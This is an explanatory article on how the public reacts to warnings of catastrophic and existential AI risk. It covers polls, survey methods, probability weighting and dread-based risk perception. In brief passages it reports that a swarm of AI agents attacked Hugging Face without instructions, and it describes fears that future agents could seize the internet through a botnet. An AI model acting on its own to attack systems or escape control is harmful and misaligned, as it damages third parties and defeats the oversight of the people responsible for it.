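# Public reaction to warnings of catastrophic AI risk, and support for regulation

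## What the warnings say and how reactions to them are measured

Catastrophic AI risk is the chance that artificial intelligence causes mass death or lasting, large-scale damage to society. Existential risk is the subset in which humans go extinct or permanently lose control. Since 2023, researchers and the heads of the companies that build the most capable systems have warned the public about both. Many of them call the worst outcome unlikely, but few rule it out. Pollsters and social scientists have studied whether lay people believe the warnings, whether they become afraid, whom they then trust, and what they want governments to do. Most of this research is American, and much of it dates from 2025 and 2026.

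Several steps lie between hearing a warning and wanting a law, and people can stop at any of them. Listeners have to judge how likely the catastrophe is. Whatever likelihood they assign, they may also feel dread, risk researchers' term for the feeling evoked by a hazard that seems uncontrollable, involuntary, fatal and catastrophic. The warning may change what they believe about AI or only repeat what they already believed. Fear can then raise or lower trust in the companies and governments that manage the risk, and it may or may not lead to support for safety rules. Support for a rule also depends partly on framing, meaning which side of the risk a speaker stresses, such as extinction, jobs or national rivalry. Finally, politicians feel pressure only if voters care enough about AI to act on the views they give pollsters.

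### The warnings of 2023 and 2026

The best-known warning is the one-sentence Statement on AI Risk, which the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, released on 30 May 2023. Its signatories want "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" to be "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), they included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, both winners of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. The chief executives of three leading AI companies also signed: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. No leader of Meta signed. The statement gives no probability or date for extinction, doesn't explain how it would happen and proposes no policy, which probably made it easier for people who disagree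 on these points to sign. From the beginning, the Center also used public opinion to support its case, citing a poll in which 61% of Americans believed that AI threatens humanity's future.

The warnings of 2026 came with more specific requests. On 28 July, employees of the leading AI companies published a letter titled "Pacing the Frontier". *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that more than 1,200 people signed it, including some senior executives. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger thezvi, reproduces much of the text. The signers fear that progress could accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems, and they add that competitive pressure discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. They want the U.S. government to back an international effort to build the "technical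 and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They are asking for the ability to slow development if needed, but not yet for a slowdown.

Six weeks later, on 8 September, Jacob Coxon announced that he was leaving the AI industry because OpenAI and Anthropic were "gambling with our lives" (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Coxon, aged 27, had worked for three years at the two companies on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model. The next day Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment, the problem of making an AI system behave as people intend, wrote publicly that Coxon was right and that people at the company do believe AI could kill all humans. He gave his own estimate of the chance: "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." He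 also wrote that Anthropic does not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence, a system far more capable than any human.

Both men were warning about future AI models, not the products that people use today. According to IBTimes Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*, Coxon told CNN that current models carry no risk of extinction because they are "not intelligent enough to outsmart us" to that degree. Hubinger likewise called the risk from current models low. This distinction matters when measuring public reaction, because people who have seen only the headline may reasonably think the danger comes from the chatbot on their phone.

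Amodei published his own essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), in the same month. Its central demand is "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." His two reasons are that AI has begun to speed up the building of better AI (recursive self-improvement) and that in July a swarm of OpenAI's software agents attacked the company Hugging Face without instructions to do so. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet through a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He does not want to stop training new models. He writes that slowing down made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones.

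The warnings describe different things. Hubinger's claim is about everyone dying within ten years. The most concrete scenario in Amodei's essay is an enormous act of computer sabotage within one year, with worse to follow if capabilities keep growing and safeguards do not. Someone can reject the first warning and accept the second, and a survey that measures only whether people "worry about AI" will not show this difference.

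### In what sense the risk is improbable

Every estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe is somebody's judgement, because there are no past catastrophes from which to calculate a frequency. One much-cited figure comes from a survey of machine-learning researchers that Katja Grace and colleagues published in 2018. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) summarises the result as a median 5% probability that human-level AI would lead to outcomes such as human extinction. Half the researchers answered 5% or more and half answered 5% or less, so the median can hide very wide disagreement. The 5% also applies only if AI reaches human level, whenever that may be, and the researchers gave their answers years before ChatGPT appeared at the end of 2022.

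Hubinger's estimate is further from the researchers' than it looks, because his figure is at least double theirs and covers only ten years. The chance of an event within ten years can't exceed the chance of its happening at any time, so his answer to the researchers' question would also have to be above 10%, and possibly well above. However, this is one man's estimate, and according to Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’*, Anthropic has not adopted it as the company's view.

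At the low end, prominent sceptics have attacked the claim without offering a lower estimate. The editors of *Nature* wrote in 2023 that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive" and asked for attention to present harms. Gold (2026), an engineer who builds AI infrastructure, objects to putting any number on the risk in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*. He points out that no one has observed an extinction caused by AI and that no field has a track record of predicting one. Yet most non-technical people who hear "10%" from the head of alignment science at Anthropic will take it for an expert estimate, like one from an epidemiologist.

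This is a good objection to the precision of the figures, but a weaker one to using rough probabilities at all. In *Big bang, low bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2024) replies that the probabilities in risk management are often imprecise and contested, and that experts have to extract them from qualitative judgement. He argues that working with such estimates cannot be avoided when doing nothing is one of the options. Someone who declines to estimate the probability and carries on as before is still acting as though it were small.

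In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, a follow-up published in November 2026, Amodei rejects the picture of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. He thinks the size of the risk depends on how companies build AI and how societies govern it, and that the right choices can make it very small, though never zero. If he is right, a forecast of 10% is partly a forecast of what people will do, including how they will respond to the warnings.

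Both the 5% median and a figure a little above 10% make survival much more likely than extinction, but either risk is high by the standards of safety engineering. Price recalls that NASA's managers aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of losing a Space Shuttle, while the agency's engineers thought the real figure was about 1 in 100. The shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986 and killed its crew of seven. A 5% risk is five times what those engineers estimated for a single launch. Price puts the rate of serious accidents in commercial aviation at about one in 10 million flights. He suggests this rate as a very crude upper limit on the risk anyone should accept from an AI that threatens the species.

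Price's principle is that the worse a possible failure is, the less probable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. A 1 in 100,000 chance of seven deaths is an expected loss of 0.00007 lives. If the permitted probability falls in strict proportion to the harm, a failure that could kill eight billion people would need odds of about 1 in 114 trillion, a test that hardly any new technology could meet. Philosophers use the name "Pascal's mugging" for the worry that a sufficiently terrible prediction can require action however improbable it is. Price thinks the objection is reasonable but does not apply here, since the probabilities that people claim for AI disaster are "very far from tiny". That reply works only for people who accept something like the 5% figure and don't regard it as a guess, so the dispute over whether the risk is rare depends on how far the experts' judgement can be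 trusted.

### Polls, correlations and experiments

Surveys provide three kinds of evidence about how the public reacts, and people often use one kind to answer a question that only another kind can answer.

An opinion poll estimates how many people hold a view. The news agency Reuters and the polling firm Ipsos ran one that ended on 20 September 2026, less than two weeks after Coxon resigned. According to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, 55% of respondents thought that slowing AI development would be a good thing and 13% a bad thing, and 69% had followed the news that AI companies were calling for a slowdown. The poll cannot show whether the companies' warnings produced the majority for slowing down, because many of those respondents may have held the same opinion in August, and there is no comparable group of Americans who never heard the news.

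A correlational survey measures several views in the same people and shows which go together. Suppose people who followed news about AI supported a slowdown more than those who did not. The news may have persuaded them, but people who already feared AI may also be more likely to read about it, or a general distrust of technology companies may cause both the reading and the opinion. Researchers can adjust only for factors they measured, such as age, education and party.

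Hoes and Gilardi ran three survey experiments in 2024, with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. They randomly assigned each participant to one of four groups. One group read five headlines, each with a short lead text, about AI as a threat to human existence. A second read five about harms that AI does now or soon, such as bias and misinformation, a third read five about AI's benefits, and a control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in tone between newspapers would not affect the comparison. Because the assignment was random, the groups were alike on average in their politics, education and earlier fears, so any later difference in their answers larger than chance would explain comes from the headlines.

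Experiments are therefore the only one of the three methods that can show what a message causes. Their findings are narrow, though, because reading five headlines for a paid survey is very different from hearing about AI for months from colleagues, politicians and television. Testing many outcomes can also produce false positives by chance. Hoes and Gilardi had 69 hypotheses, and at the usual 5% threshold three or four of them would look true even if the headlines had no effect. They guarded against this by preregistering the hypotheses (publishing them before collecting the data) and by reporting results adjusted for the number of tests.

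### Reading the numbers

A poll's margin of error accounts for chance in the selection of respondents. In about 95 of every 100 random samples of the same size, the true share of the population lies within this margin of the sample's result. For a share *p* in a sample of *n* people, the formula is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For the 1,277 adults in the Reuters/Ipsos poll and a share of one half, it gives 2.7 percentage points, which fits the reported margin of 3. The 55% who favour slowing down therefore represent between 52% and 58% of Americans, a majority even at the low end.

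A change between two polls is less certain than a single poll's result, because both polls contain chance error. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll in September, 39% said AI was having a negative effect on society, up from 36% in August. If the August sample was about as large as September's, the margin of error on the difference is roughly 4 points, so the 3-point rise could be chance. Margins of error also don't cover errors caused by question wording.

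Experimenters usually compare averages, but a "point" means different things on different scales. Hoes and Gilardi measured the same belief on a scale from 1 to 5 and on another from 1 to 10, and the existential headlines shifted it by 0.25 and 0.31 points respectively. The second shift is larger in points but covers a smaller part of its scale. A standardised effect size makes such results easier to compare by dividing the difference between two groups' averages by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual answers spread around their average. If a control group averages 3.0, the readers of a warning average 3.2 and the standard deviation is 1.0, the effect size is 0.2. By a common convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. If answers follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.2 means that the average reader of the warning is more worried than about 58% of the control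 group, compared with 50% if the warning had no effect.

Survey results depend on who answers. In a random sample, every adult has a known chance of selection, for instance because the pollster draws home addresses by lot and writes to the people who live there. An opt-in panel is a pool of volunteers who have signed up to take online surveys, often for small payments. An online survey can use either kind of sample, since some firms recruit by random address and then send their questions over the internet. Pollsters weight the volunteers so that their age, sex and education match the census. But people who take online surveys may also be more at ease with technology than their neighbours, which the census does not measure and which could matter a good deal on a question about AI. The formula for the margin of error assumes random selection, so for an opt-in panel it gives at best an approximation,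 and only if the weighting has worked.

Hoes and Gilardi recruited their participants through Prolific, an opt-in panel, and balanced the samples for ideology and gender. Using an opt-in panel does less harm in an experiment than in a poll, because random assignment still makes the groups comparable. The volunteers' average level of worry is a poor guide to the country's, but a headline's effect on them is a better guide to its effect on other people, unless the volunteers differ in a way that affects their response. For example, if most of them have already heard the argument that AI could end humanity, five more headlines will probably move them less than they would move somebody new to it.

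## How people judge the odds of an AI catastrophe

In the autumn of 2026, three pollsters asked Americans about the danger AI poses to human survival, and the share who gave a worried answer ranged from a third to almost three quarters. The lowest figure is in ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026), which reports that 33% of adults see a "high risk" of human extinction due to the growth of AI. Ipsos questioned 2,545 people for ABC and *The Washington Post* between 9 and 13 October, using a panel it recruits from randomly selected addresses. A month earlier, the London firm Public First polled 2,064 adults online for the news site Politico, and 63% saw at least a moderate risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) rounds this up to "about two-thirds". The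 highest figure is in Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, in which 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival".

These figures are consistent. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5%, as the median machine-learning researcher does, may well call that a moderate risk when Public First asks, and tell Quinnipiac that she is very concerned because the outcome would be so terrible. When Ipsos asks how high the risk is, she may choose something below "high", because 5% looks small beside the chance that AI will eliminate jobs. The same estimate would then put her in the 63% and the 73% but not the 33%.

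### "Risk", "concern" and "could"

Most of the gap between the Politico and ABC figures comes from the middle of the scale. In the Politico poll, 17% chose "almost certain", 20% a significant risk, 26% a moderate one, and 22% a very small risk or none (Landymore, 2026, *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*). The remaining 15% presumably didn't know. Without the moderate answers, the total falls from 63% to 37%, only four points above ABC's. ABC's "high risk" also seems to combine two answers, because the Czech news site iDNES.cz, reporting on the same poll, writes of a "high or very high" risk of job losses. So about a third of Americans chose the upper part of the scale in both polls.

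The third of people who see a high risk of extinction don't necessarily think it is likely. In everyday speech "risk" covers how bad an outcome would be as well as how likely it is, so someone who expects a 5% chance of extinction could reasonably call the risk high, as a safety engineer would. How people rank the dangers is probably more informative than the 33% itself, since the same respondents applied the same words to each danger. According to ABC News, 73% see a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, 65% of many jobs disappearing, 62% of people losing the ability to make their own decisions and 54% of greater economic inequality. Extinction comes last, well behind harms that people can already read about in the news.

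The word "could" makes the Politico result harder to interpret. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) quotes Politico's summary that AI "could destroy humanity one day". A respondent may be almost certain that AI could do this, just as most people are certain that a nuclear war could happen, without expecting either. Landymore's headline calls the majority "terrified", but Public First asked about the size of a risk, which people can rate as significant while feeling calm.

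Quinnipiac's figure is the weakest measure of how likely people think a catastrophe is. In 2023 Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, examined a similar question from the polling firm YouGov. It explained that respondents who say they are "concerned" about AI ending the human race may mean that they think it is likely, that it would be terrible if it happened, or that the thought makes them anxious. In YouGov's poll, 46% were very or somewhat concerned. When Rethink Priorities asked how much people worry in their daily lives about AI's negative effects, 72% answered only a little or not at all.

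The phrase "threaten human survival" also does not specify who or what would pose the threat. When Quinnipiac asked which concerned them more, 52% of respondents chose humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% chose autonomous AI agents. Some of the 73% are therefore probably thinking of a terrorist or a hostile government rather than the loss of control that Hubinger and Coxon warned about. People can fear both. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people, but respondents did not have to rank that fear against another.

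### Ten years, fifty years or ever

Far fewer people call extinction likely when the question sets a time limit. In the spring of 2023, YouGov asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction, without giving a period, and 44% said very or somewhat likely. That April, Rethink Priorities put two versions with time limits to 2,444 Americans from the Prolific panel. Using a statistical model to project their answers to the adult population, it estimated that 22% thought extinction at least moderately likely within 50 years and 9% within 10 years. The most common answer was "not at all likely". When people were asked which of several dangers would most probably cause human extinction, only 4% chose AI, while 42% chose nuclear war.

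Surveys of the same public therefore produced figures of 44%, 22%, 9% and 4% within a short time. The time period in the question explains the drop from 22% to 9%, because Rethink Priorities changed nothing else. It probably explains only part of the drop from 44%, since many people read "somewhat likely" as weaker than "moderately likely". The 4% measures something different, because a person can think AI is quite dangerous and still think nuclear weapons are more dangerous.

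All of this predates the warnings of 2026. In a newer poll of 3,008 registered voters, conducted between 29 May and 3 June, 27% called it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). The 25% in the title excludes those who also rank AI among their most important issues. Because the questions differ, comparing the 27% with YouGov's 44% or with the 9% doesn't show whether fear of extinction has risen or fallen since 2023.

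YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* offers a better comparison over time. The share of liberals who are concerned about AI ending humanity rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%. The October poll also shows a party gap, with 40% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans seeing a high risk of extinction. One possible reason is that President Trump has called the warnings a hoax and his supporters believe him, though these polls are also consistent with other explanations. The gap is narrower in the Politico poll, where 70% of Kamala Harris's voters and 60% of Trump's see at least a moderate risk, and equal shares of each group choose "almost certain".

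### Asking for a percentage

Numbers avoid the vagueness of words like "moderate", but they have their own problems. *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues, 2024) compared 396 registered American voters with 118 experts who had published at one of three leading machine-learning conferences. In October 2023, each participant rated the likelihood and impact of 18 risks of advanced AI, from loss of privacy to human extinction. The question on extinction covered "the next decade or two", and participants answered on a slider from 0% to 100%.

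Voters and experts both considered existential risks much less likely than economic or ethical ones, and much more damaging. But voters gave the existential risks higher probabilities than experts did, and the difference was far larger than chance would explain. Voters who thought geopolitical conflict or a financial meltdown likely also tended to think catastrophe likely, while the experts' answers on these risks were more independent. This suggests that many lay people imagine an AI catastrophe growing out of misuse, war or economic collapse, which fits Quinnipiac's result.

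Gruetzemacher and colleagues do not decide which group is closer to the truth. Voters may overestimate the danger because the subject is so emotive, and experts may have reasons to play down a risk that they could themselves be causing. The samples are also weak. The researchers emailed 8,000 experts and only 120 (1.5%) agreed to take part, so this group may be more or less worried than experts in general. The voters came from an online panel, and after weighting to match the electorate, their 396 answers provide about as much information as 141 answers from a simple random sample.

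The slider probably affected the answers. It started at zero, so anyone who didn't touch it recorded a probability of 0%, and people who drag a marker upwards tend to stop at the first value that seems acceptable. Both effects lower the estimates, but because they apply to voters and experts alike, they distort the comparison between the groups less than they distort either group's estimates. The slider also moved in steps of one percentage point, which can raise some people's estimates. A participant who believes the chance is 1 in 10,000 has to choose between 0% and 1%, and 1% is a hundred times too high.

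Survey results also depend on which average a researcher reports. Suppose that 100 people estimate the chance of extinction, and 70 say 1%, 20 say 10% and 10 say 50%. The median is 1%. The mean is (70 × 1 + 20 × 10 + 10 × 50) / 100 = 7.7%. One newspaper could report that the typical American puts the risk at 1% and another that Americans on average put it at nearly 8%, and both would be correct. The ten people who said 50% account for 5 of the 7.7 percentage points. They may not mean that figure literally, since Fischhoff and Bruine de Bruin (1999), in *Fifty–Fifty = 50%?*, found that people often answer "50%" when they have no idea. Without those ten, the mean drops to 3% and the median stays at 1%.

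Real answers are skewed in the same way. Rethink Priorities asked respondents to guess what share of Americans believe that extinction by AI within ten years is at least moderately likely. The median guess was 13% and the mean was 18%, while 9% said they believed it themselves. The guesses may be too high, or some people may have hidden their own belief for fear of seeming unhinged. Gruetzemacher and colleagues compare means, so a minority of voters with very high estimates could account for part of the gap between voters and experts. The autumn 2026 polls offered verbal categories, so they can't show whether lay people's percentages have risen since.

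### How much weight a small probability gets

Someone may accept that the chance of a catastrophe is 5% and still treat it as though it were larger when deciding what to do. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman measured this tendency in *Advances in Prospect Theory* (1992). They asked 25 graduate students to choose between certain sums of money and gambles with stated odds, and worked out from the choices how much influence each probability had. For losses, they described the result with the function

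w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ), with γ = 0.69,

where p is the stated probability and w(p) its decision weight, the influence it has on the choice. If γ were 1, the weight would equal the probability. For p = 0.01, the numerator is 0.01^0.69 = 0.0417. The sum in the denominator is 0.0417 + 0.9931 = 1.0348, which becomes 1.0508 when raised to the power 1/0.69. Dividing 0.0417 by 1.0508 gives 0.040, so a 1% chance of a loss counts about as much as a 4% chance would for someone who weighed probabilities at face value.

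| Stated probability of a loss | Decision weight |
|---|---|
| 1% | 4% |
| 5% | 11% |
| 10% | 17% |
| 50% | 45% |
| 90% | 77% |

People give small probabilities too much weight and large ones too little. If they weigh AI risk this way, the researchers' median estimate of 5% would influence them about as much as 11% should, and 10%, the lower bound of Hubinger's estimate, about as much as 17% should. This weighting also implies that people value eliminating a small risk more than an equal reduction that leaves some of it. Cutting a risk from 5% to 4% lowers its weight in their decisions by about 1.5 points, while cutting it from 1% to zero lowers it by 4. A promise like Amodei's, to make the risk very small but never zero, may therefore leave listeners feeling that much of it remains.

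The formula applies only loosely to AI risk. The students were choosing between modest sums of money, and most people never hear a single agreed probability for an AI disaster. A decision weight also measures how much a probability affects a choice, rather than how likely the person thinks the outcome is, so a student who acts as if 1% were 4% still knows that it is 1%. Tversky and Kahneman tested nothing below 1%, and in an earlier paper, *Prospect Theory* (1979), they had remarked that people either overweight extremely unlikely events or ignore them. The formula is therefore a poor guide to the reactions of someone who thinks the chance of extinction is one in a million. It also gives a probability the same weight whether the loss is ten dollars or everyone's life, so it doesn't cover probability neglect, the habit of reacting to how bad an outcome is while giving little weight to its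 odds.

### Hearing about a rare event and living without it

People who learn the odds from experience often make the opposite mistake and give rare events too little weight. Hertwig, Barron, Weber and Erev (2004), in *Decisions from Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, gave students pairs of gambles. Half the students read a description of the outcomes and their probabilities. The others saw only two buttons on a screen and could press each as often as they liked to see what it paid before making a choice that counted. One pair offered a certain loss of 3 or a 10% chance of losing 32. Most students who read the odds took the certain loss, as overweighting would predict, while most of those who pressed the buttons took the gamble.

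Part of the explanation is that small samples often miss rare events. The students typically pressed about 15 times, or seven or eight times for each button. Someone who samples a 10% event seven times has a 0.9^7 = 48% chance of never seeing it, and people who never see it will naturally conclude that the button is safe. With a 1% event, 61% of people will not have seen it even after 50 trials.

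People can learn about the odds of an AI catastrophe on the scale of extinction only from descriptions, not from experience, because everyone who can answer a poll has observed zero human extinctions, whatever the true probability is. This suggests that people will tend to give a warning with a number in it, such as Hubinger's, more weight than the number deserves.

However, people do have experience of AI, and nearly all of it is harmless. Someone who has asked a chatbot for recipes and help with emails several hundred times has in effect pressed a button several hundred times without a disaster. That record is weak evidence about the future models that Coxon and Hubinger fear, but it may reassure people, especially when nobody is reminding them of the warnings. Smaller accidents, such as the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, could have the opposite effect by showing people that AI agents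 sometimes do serious damage without being told to.

On balance, an unprecedented catastrophe is closer to a gamble whose odds people are told than to one they learn about through repeated experience. Never having seen such a catastrophe pushes people's judgment the other way, but nobody has measured how strongly. Polls may well make people respond more as they would to a described risk, because the question brings up extinction when they were not thinking about it. That would help explain why, in 2023, 22% of Americans called extinction within 50 years at least moderately likely, while 72% worried little or not at all about AI from day to day.

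### What comes to mind, and what films put there

When people don't know how often something happens, they often judge how likely it is by how easily they can think of examples. Tversky and Kahneman called this the availability heuristic in their 1973 paper *Availability*. They asked people whether the letter K appears more often as the first or third letter in English words. Most said the first, because words that begin with K are easier to recall, but K is more common as the third letter. The shortcut works well enough when memorable things are also frequent, but fails when something is memorable for another reason, such as heavy news coverage.

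Public First polled people from 13 to 15 September 2026, within a week of Coxon's resignation, when the idea that AI could kill everyone was unusually easy to recall. People who judge how likely something is by how easily it comes to mind (the availability heuristic) would give higher estimates at such a time, but a single poll can't show whether they did.

The wording of a question can also affect answers by suggesting an image of AI. In early 2023, Monmouth University described AI to respondents as "computers that can think for themselves", and only 9% expected it to do more good than harm. A few months later, Rethink Priorities used a different description and found that 48% did. Rethink Priorities suspects that Monmouth's phrase made people picture a hostile machine with a will of its own, but Rethink Priorities also gave respondents more answers to choose from, which could account for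 some of the difference.

Films have shown AI turning on people for decades. In *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968) a ship's computer murders most of its crew, and in *The Terminator* (1984) a military AI starts a nuclear war to exterminate humanity. People who have seen these films can easily picture such an event, and may find real warnings more plausible for that reason. An experiment by Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues (1985) suggests that dangers can seem less likely when they are hard to picture. Students were asked to imagine catching an invented disease. Those given familiar symptoms, such as headaches and muscle aches, afterwards thought they were more likely to catch it, while those who struggled to imagine vague symptoms, such as an inflamed liver, thought they were less likely to. An AI system that gradually acquires control over computer networks and institutions is harder to imagine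 than a robot with a gun, and people who try and fail to imagine it may conclude that it won't happen.

A film can also make a danger seem like fiction. The best evidence on this concerns climate change. In *Does tomorrow ever come?*, Lowe, Brown and colleagues (2006) questioned British cinemagoers before and after they watched *The Day After Tomorrow*, in which a new ice age arrives within days. Viewers came out more concerned about climate change, but they thought extreme events like those in the film were less likely than before. If films about AI have the same effect, they could raise the share of people who tell Quinnipiac they are concerned and lower the share who tell Ipsos the risk is high.

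## Why dread matters apart from the odds

Some viewers left *The Day After Tomorrow* more concerned about the climate but less inclined to expect extreme events. These reactions can be consistent, because fear of a hazard depends on more than how likely it is. Since the 1970s, psychologists have tried to measure the other factors.

### What makes a hazard feel risky

Fischhoff, Slovic, Lichtenstein and colleagues (1978), in *How safe is safe enough?*, recruited 76 members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, to judge 30 activities and technologies, including swimming, vaccinations, handguns and nuclear power. Some participants rated risk, giving the least risky item a 10 and rating the others against it, so that 20 meant twice the risk. Others rated benefits the same way. Everyone then scored all 30 items on nine scales from 1 to 7. Five scales covered how soon the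 risk kills, how well the people exposed to it understand it, how well scientists understand it, how new it is, and how likely a mishap is to be fatal. The other four covered whether people take the risk voluntarily, whether skill or care gives protection, whether it kills people singly or in large numbers, and whether it arouses gut-level dread. Psychologists call this approach the psychometric model.

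The nine scales overlap. Hazards that people face voluntarily, for example, also tend to seem controllable and well understood. Factor analysis is a statistical method for finding a few underlying dimensions that account for such overlaps. With two dimensions, it treats a hazard's standardised score on any one scale as roughly

score = a × U + b × D,

where U and D are the hazard's positions on the two dimensions, and a and b (the loadings) measure how closely that scale follows each of them. The method chooses dimensions that account for as much of the variation in scores as possible, and researchers name them after the scales with the largest loadings. Here U is unfamiliarity, which combines newness, delayed effects and poor understanding. D is dread, which combines gut-level fear with catastrophic and fatal consequences and, in most later studies, a lack of control.

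In *What makes risk acceptable*, Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016) repeated the study in 2013 with 75 Americans recruited online. The scale for gut-level fear had loadings of 0.90 on dread and −0.20 on unfamiliarity. Squaring these loadings shows that dread explains 81% of the scale's variation and unfamiliarity 4%, for a total of 85%. Across all nine scales, dread explained 21% of the variation in 1978 and 37% in 2013, although both samples are too small for a firm comparison.

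Nuclear power was the extreme case in the early research. *Rating the Risks*, an article by Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, reports that people rated it at or near the worst end of all nine scales. League members and students judged it the riskiest of the 30 items, even though they expected it to kill fewer people in an average year than any of the others. They were thinking of a bad year, and almost 40% of respondents expected more than 10,000 deaths if the next year turned out to be disastrous. Over a quarter expected at least 100,000. The Reactor Safety Study, an official American assessment, had put the worst credible accident at 3,300 prompt deaths, with a chance of about one in two million in any year. Experts' risk ratings closely followed the number of annual deaths and had no relation to the nine scales. Experts and the public may therefore agree about the expected deaths but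 disagree about the "risk" because they mean different things by the word.

By 2013 people had grown used to nuclear power, but they still dreaded it. The table compares nuclear power's average scores in Fox-Glassman and Weber's study with those of motor vehicles, which kill far more people.

| Scale (1 to 7) | Nuclear power | Motor vehicles | Average of all 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary (1) to involuntary (7) | 5.1 | 3.0 | 2.9 |
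| Uncontrollable (1) to controllable (7) | 2.2 | 4.4 | 4.3 |
| Kills singly (1) to in large numbers (7) | 6.0 | 4.1 | 3.2 |
| Calm (1) to dread (7) | 5.3 | 2.6 | 2.8 |
| Certain not to be fatal (1) to certain to be fatal (7) | 5.7 | 4.7 | 4.2 |
| Known to science (1) to unknown (7) | 2.5 | 2.2 | 2.4 |

Nuclear power had fallen to tenth place on unfamiliarity, but only handguns had a higher perceived risk. If AI follows the same course, people could become familiar with it and still fear what it might do.

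### Dread and the wish for strict rules

The most politically important finding from this research is that the higher a hazard scores on dread, the more people want its risk reduced and the more strictly they want it regulated. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein report this in *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception*, and Slovic repeated it in *Perception of risk* (1987), the *Science* article that made the model widely known. The finding comes from comparing hazards with one another. It shows that people want stricter rules for nuclear power than for bicycles, but not that a person who comes to dread AI more will then want stricter rules for it.

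Part of the pattern also failed to replicate in 2013. In the original study, perceived risk correlated strongly with how much safer people wanted a hazard to be (0.66 and 0.75 in the two groups). Fox-Glassman and Weber found correlations of only 0.19 and 0.25, too weak to distinguish from chance with 30 hazards. Their participants rated handguns the riskiest item on the list but, on average, thought the current level of risk from handguns was about right. Participants had read in the instructions that an unacceptable risk calls for serious action "such as legislation", so this answer bears on regulation too. People may have come to accept these hazards because many had become safer since 1978. The handgun ratings suggest another explanation, that Americans can agree something is dangerous and still disagree about what the law should do about it.

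In the same data, hazards that scored higher on the overall unfamiliarity dimension seemed less risky, probably because the list contained so many well-known killers, such as smoking. But when Fox-Glassman and Weber held the other eight scales constant, newer hazards seemed riskier, and so did hazards that the people exposed to them understood well. The newness of AI may therefore add to its perceived risk, although it is hard to separate the effects of nine overlapping scales with only 30 hazards.

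Other researchers have questioned whether two dimensions are enough. Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2024), in *Novel embeddings improve the prediction of risk perception*, collected ratings of 1,004 risks on the same nine scales. They found one dominant dimension, which resembled dread and correlated at 0.82 with perceived risk. The second dimension explained only slightly more than the third, fourth or fifth, and it did not match unfamiliarity well. *Public health crisis as a stress test* covers American views of COVID-19, mpox and the vaccines against each. Catastrophic impact, fatal consequences and gut-level dread formed one dimension in all four cases, but in two of them lack of control and involuntary exposure formed a separate dimension. Loss of control is central to Coxon and Hubinger's warning, so researchers should measure it separately instead of assuming it is part of dread.

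### Where AI falls

"Artificial intelligence" was one of the 1,004 risks in Hussain and colleagues' list, but a single rating of that term combines views of chatbots, weapons and superintelligence. In *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), 1,100 Germans rated 71 more specific statements about what AI might do, in fields from medicine to warfare, for likelihood, risk, benefit and overall value. Perceived risk and benefit explained about 96% of the differences in value between the statements, while likelihood had no detectable relation to value. This is not strong evidence that people disregard the odds, because they can say how good or bad an outcome would be without considering whether it will happen.

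A companion study, *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024), found that academic AI experts saw less risk and more benefit than the public did. Neither study measured dread. Most other research concerns ordinary AI products. *A systematic literature review on risk perception of Artificial Narrow Intelligence* (2025) found that studies of AI built for particular tasks concentrate on health, consumer behaviour and finance. In those areas, familiarity, trust and privacy influence how risky people think AI is.

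No published study appears to have asked people to rate extinction by AI on the nine scales. It would probably score at least as high on dread as nuclear power did in the 1970s, because extinction is by definition fatal and catastrophic, and no one can opt out of it or escape it through personal skill. A chatbot should score much lower, because its users chose it and can close it whenever they like.

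### Feelings as a source of judgements

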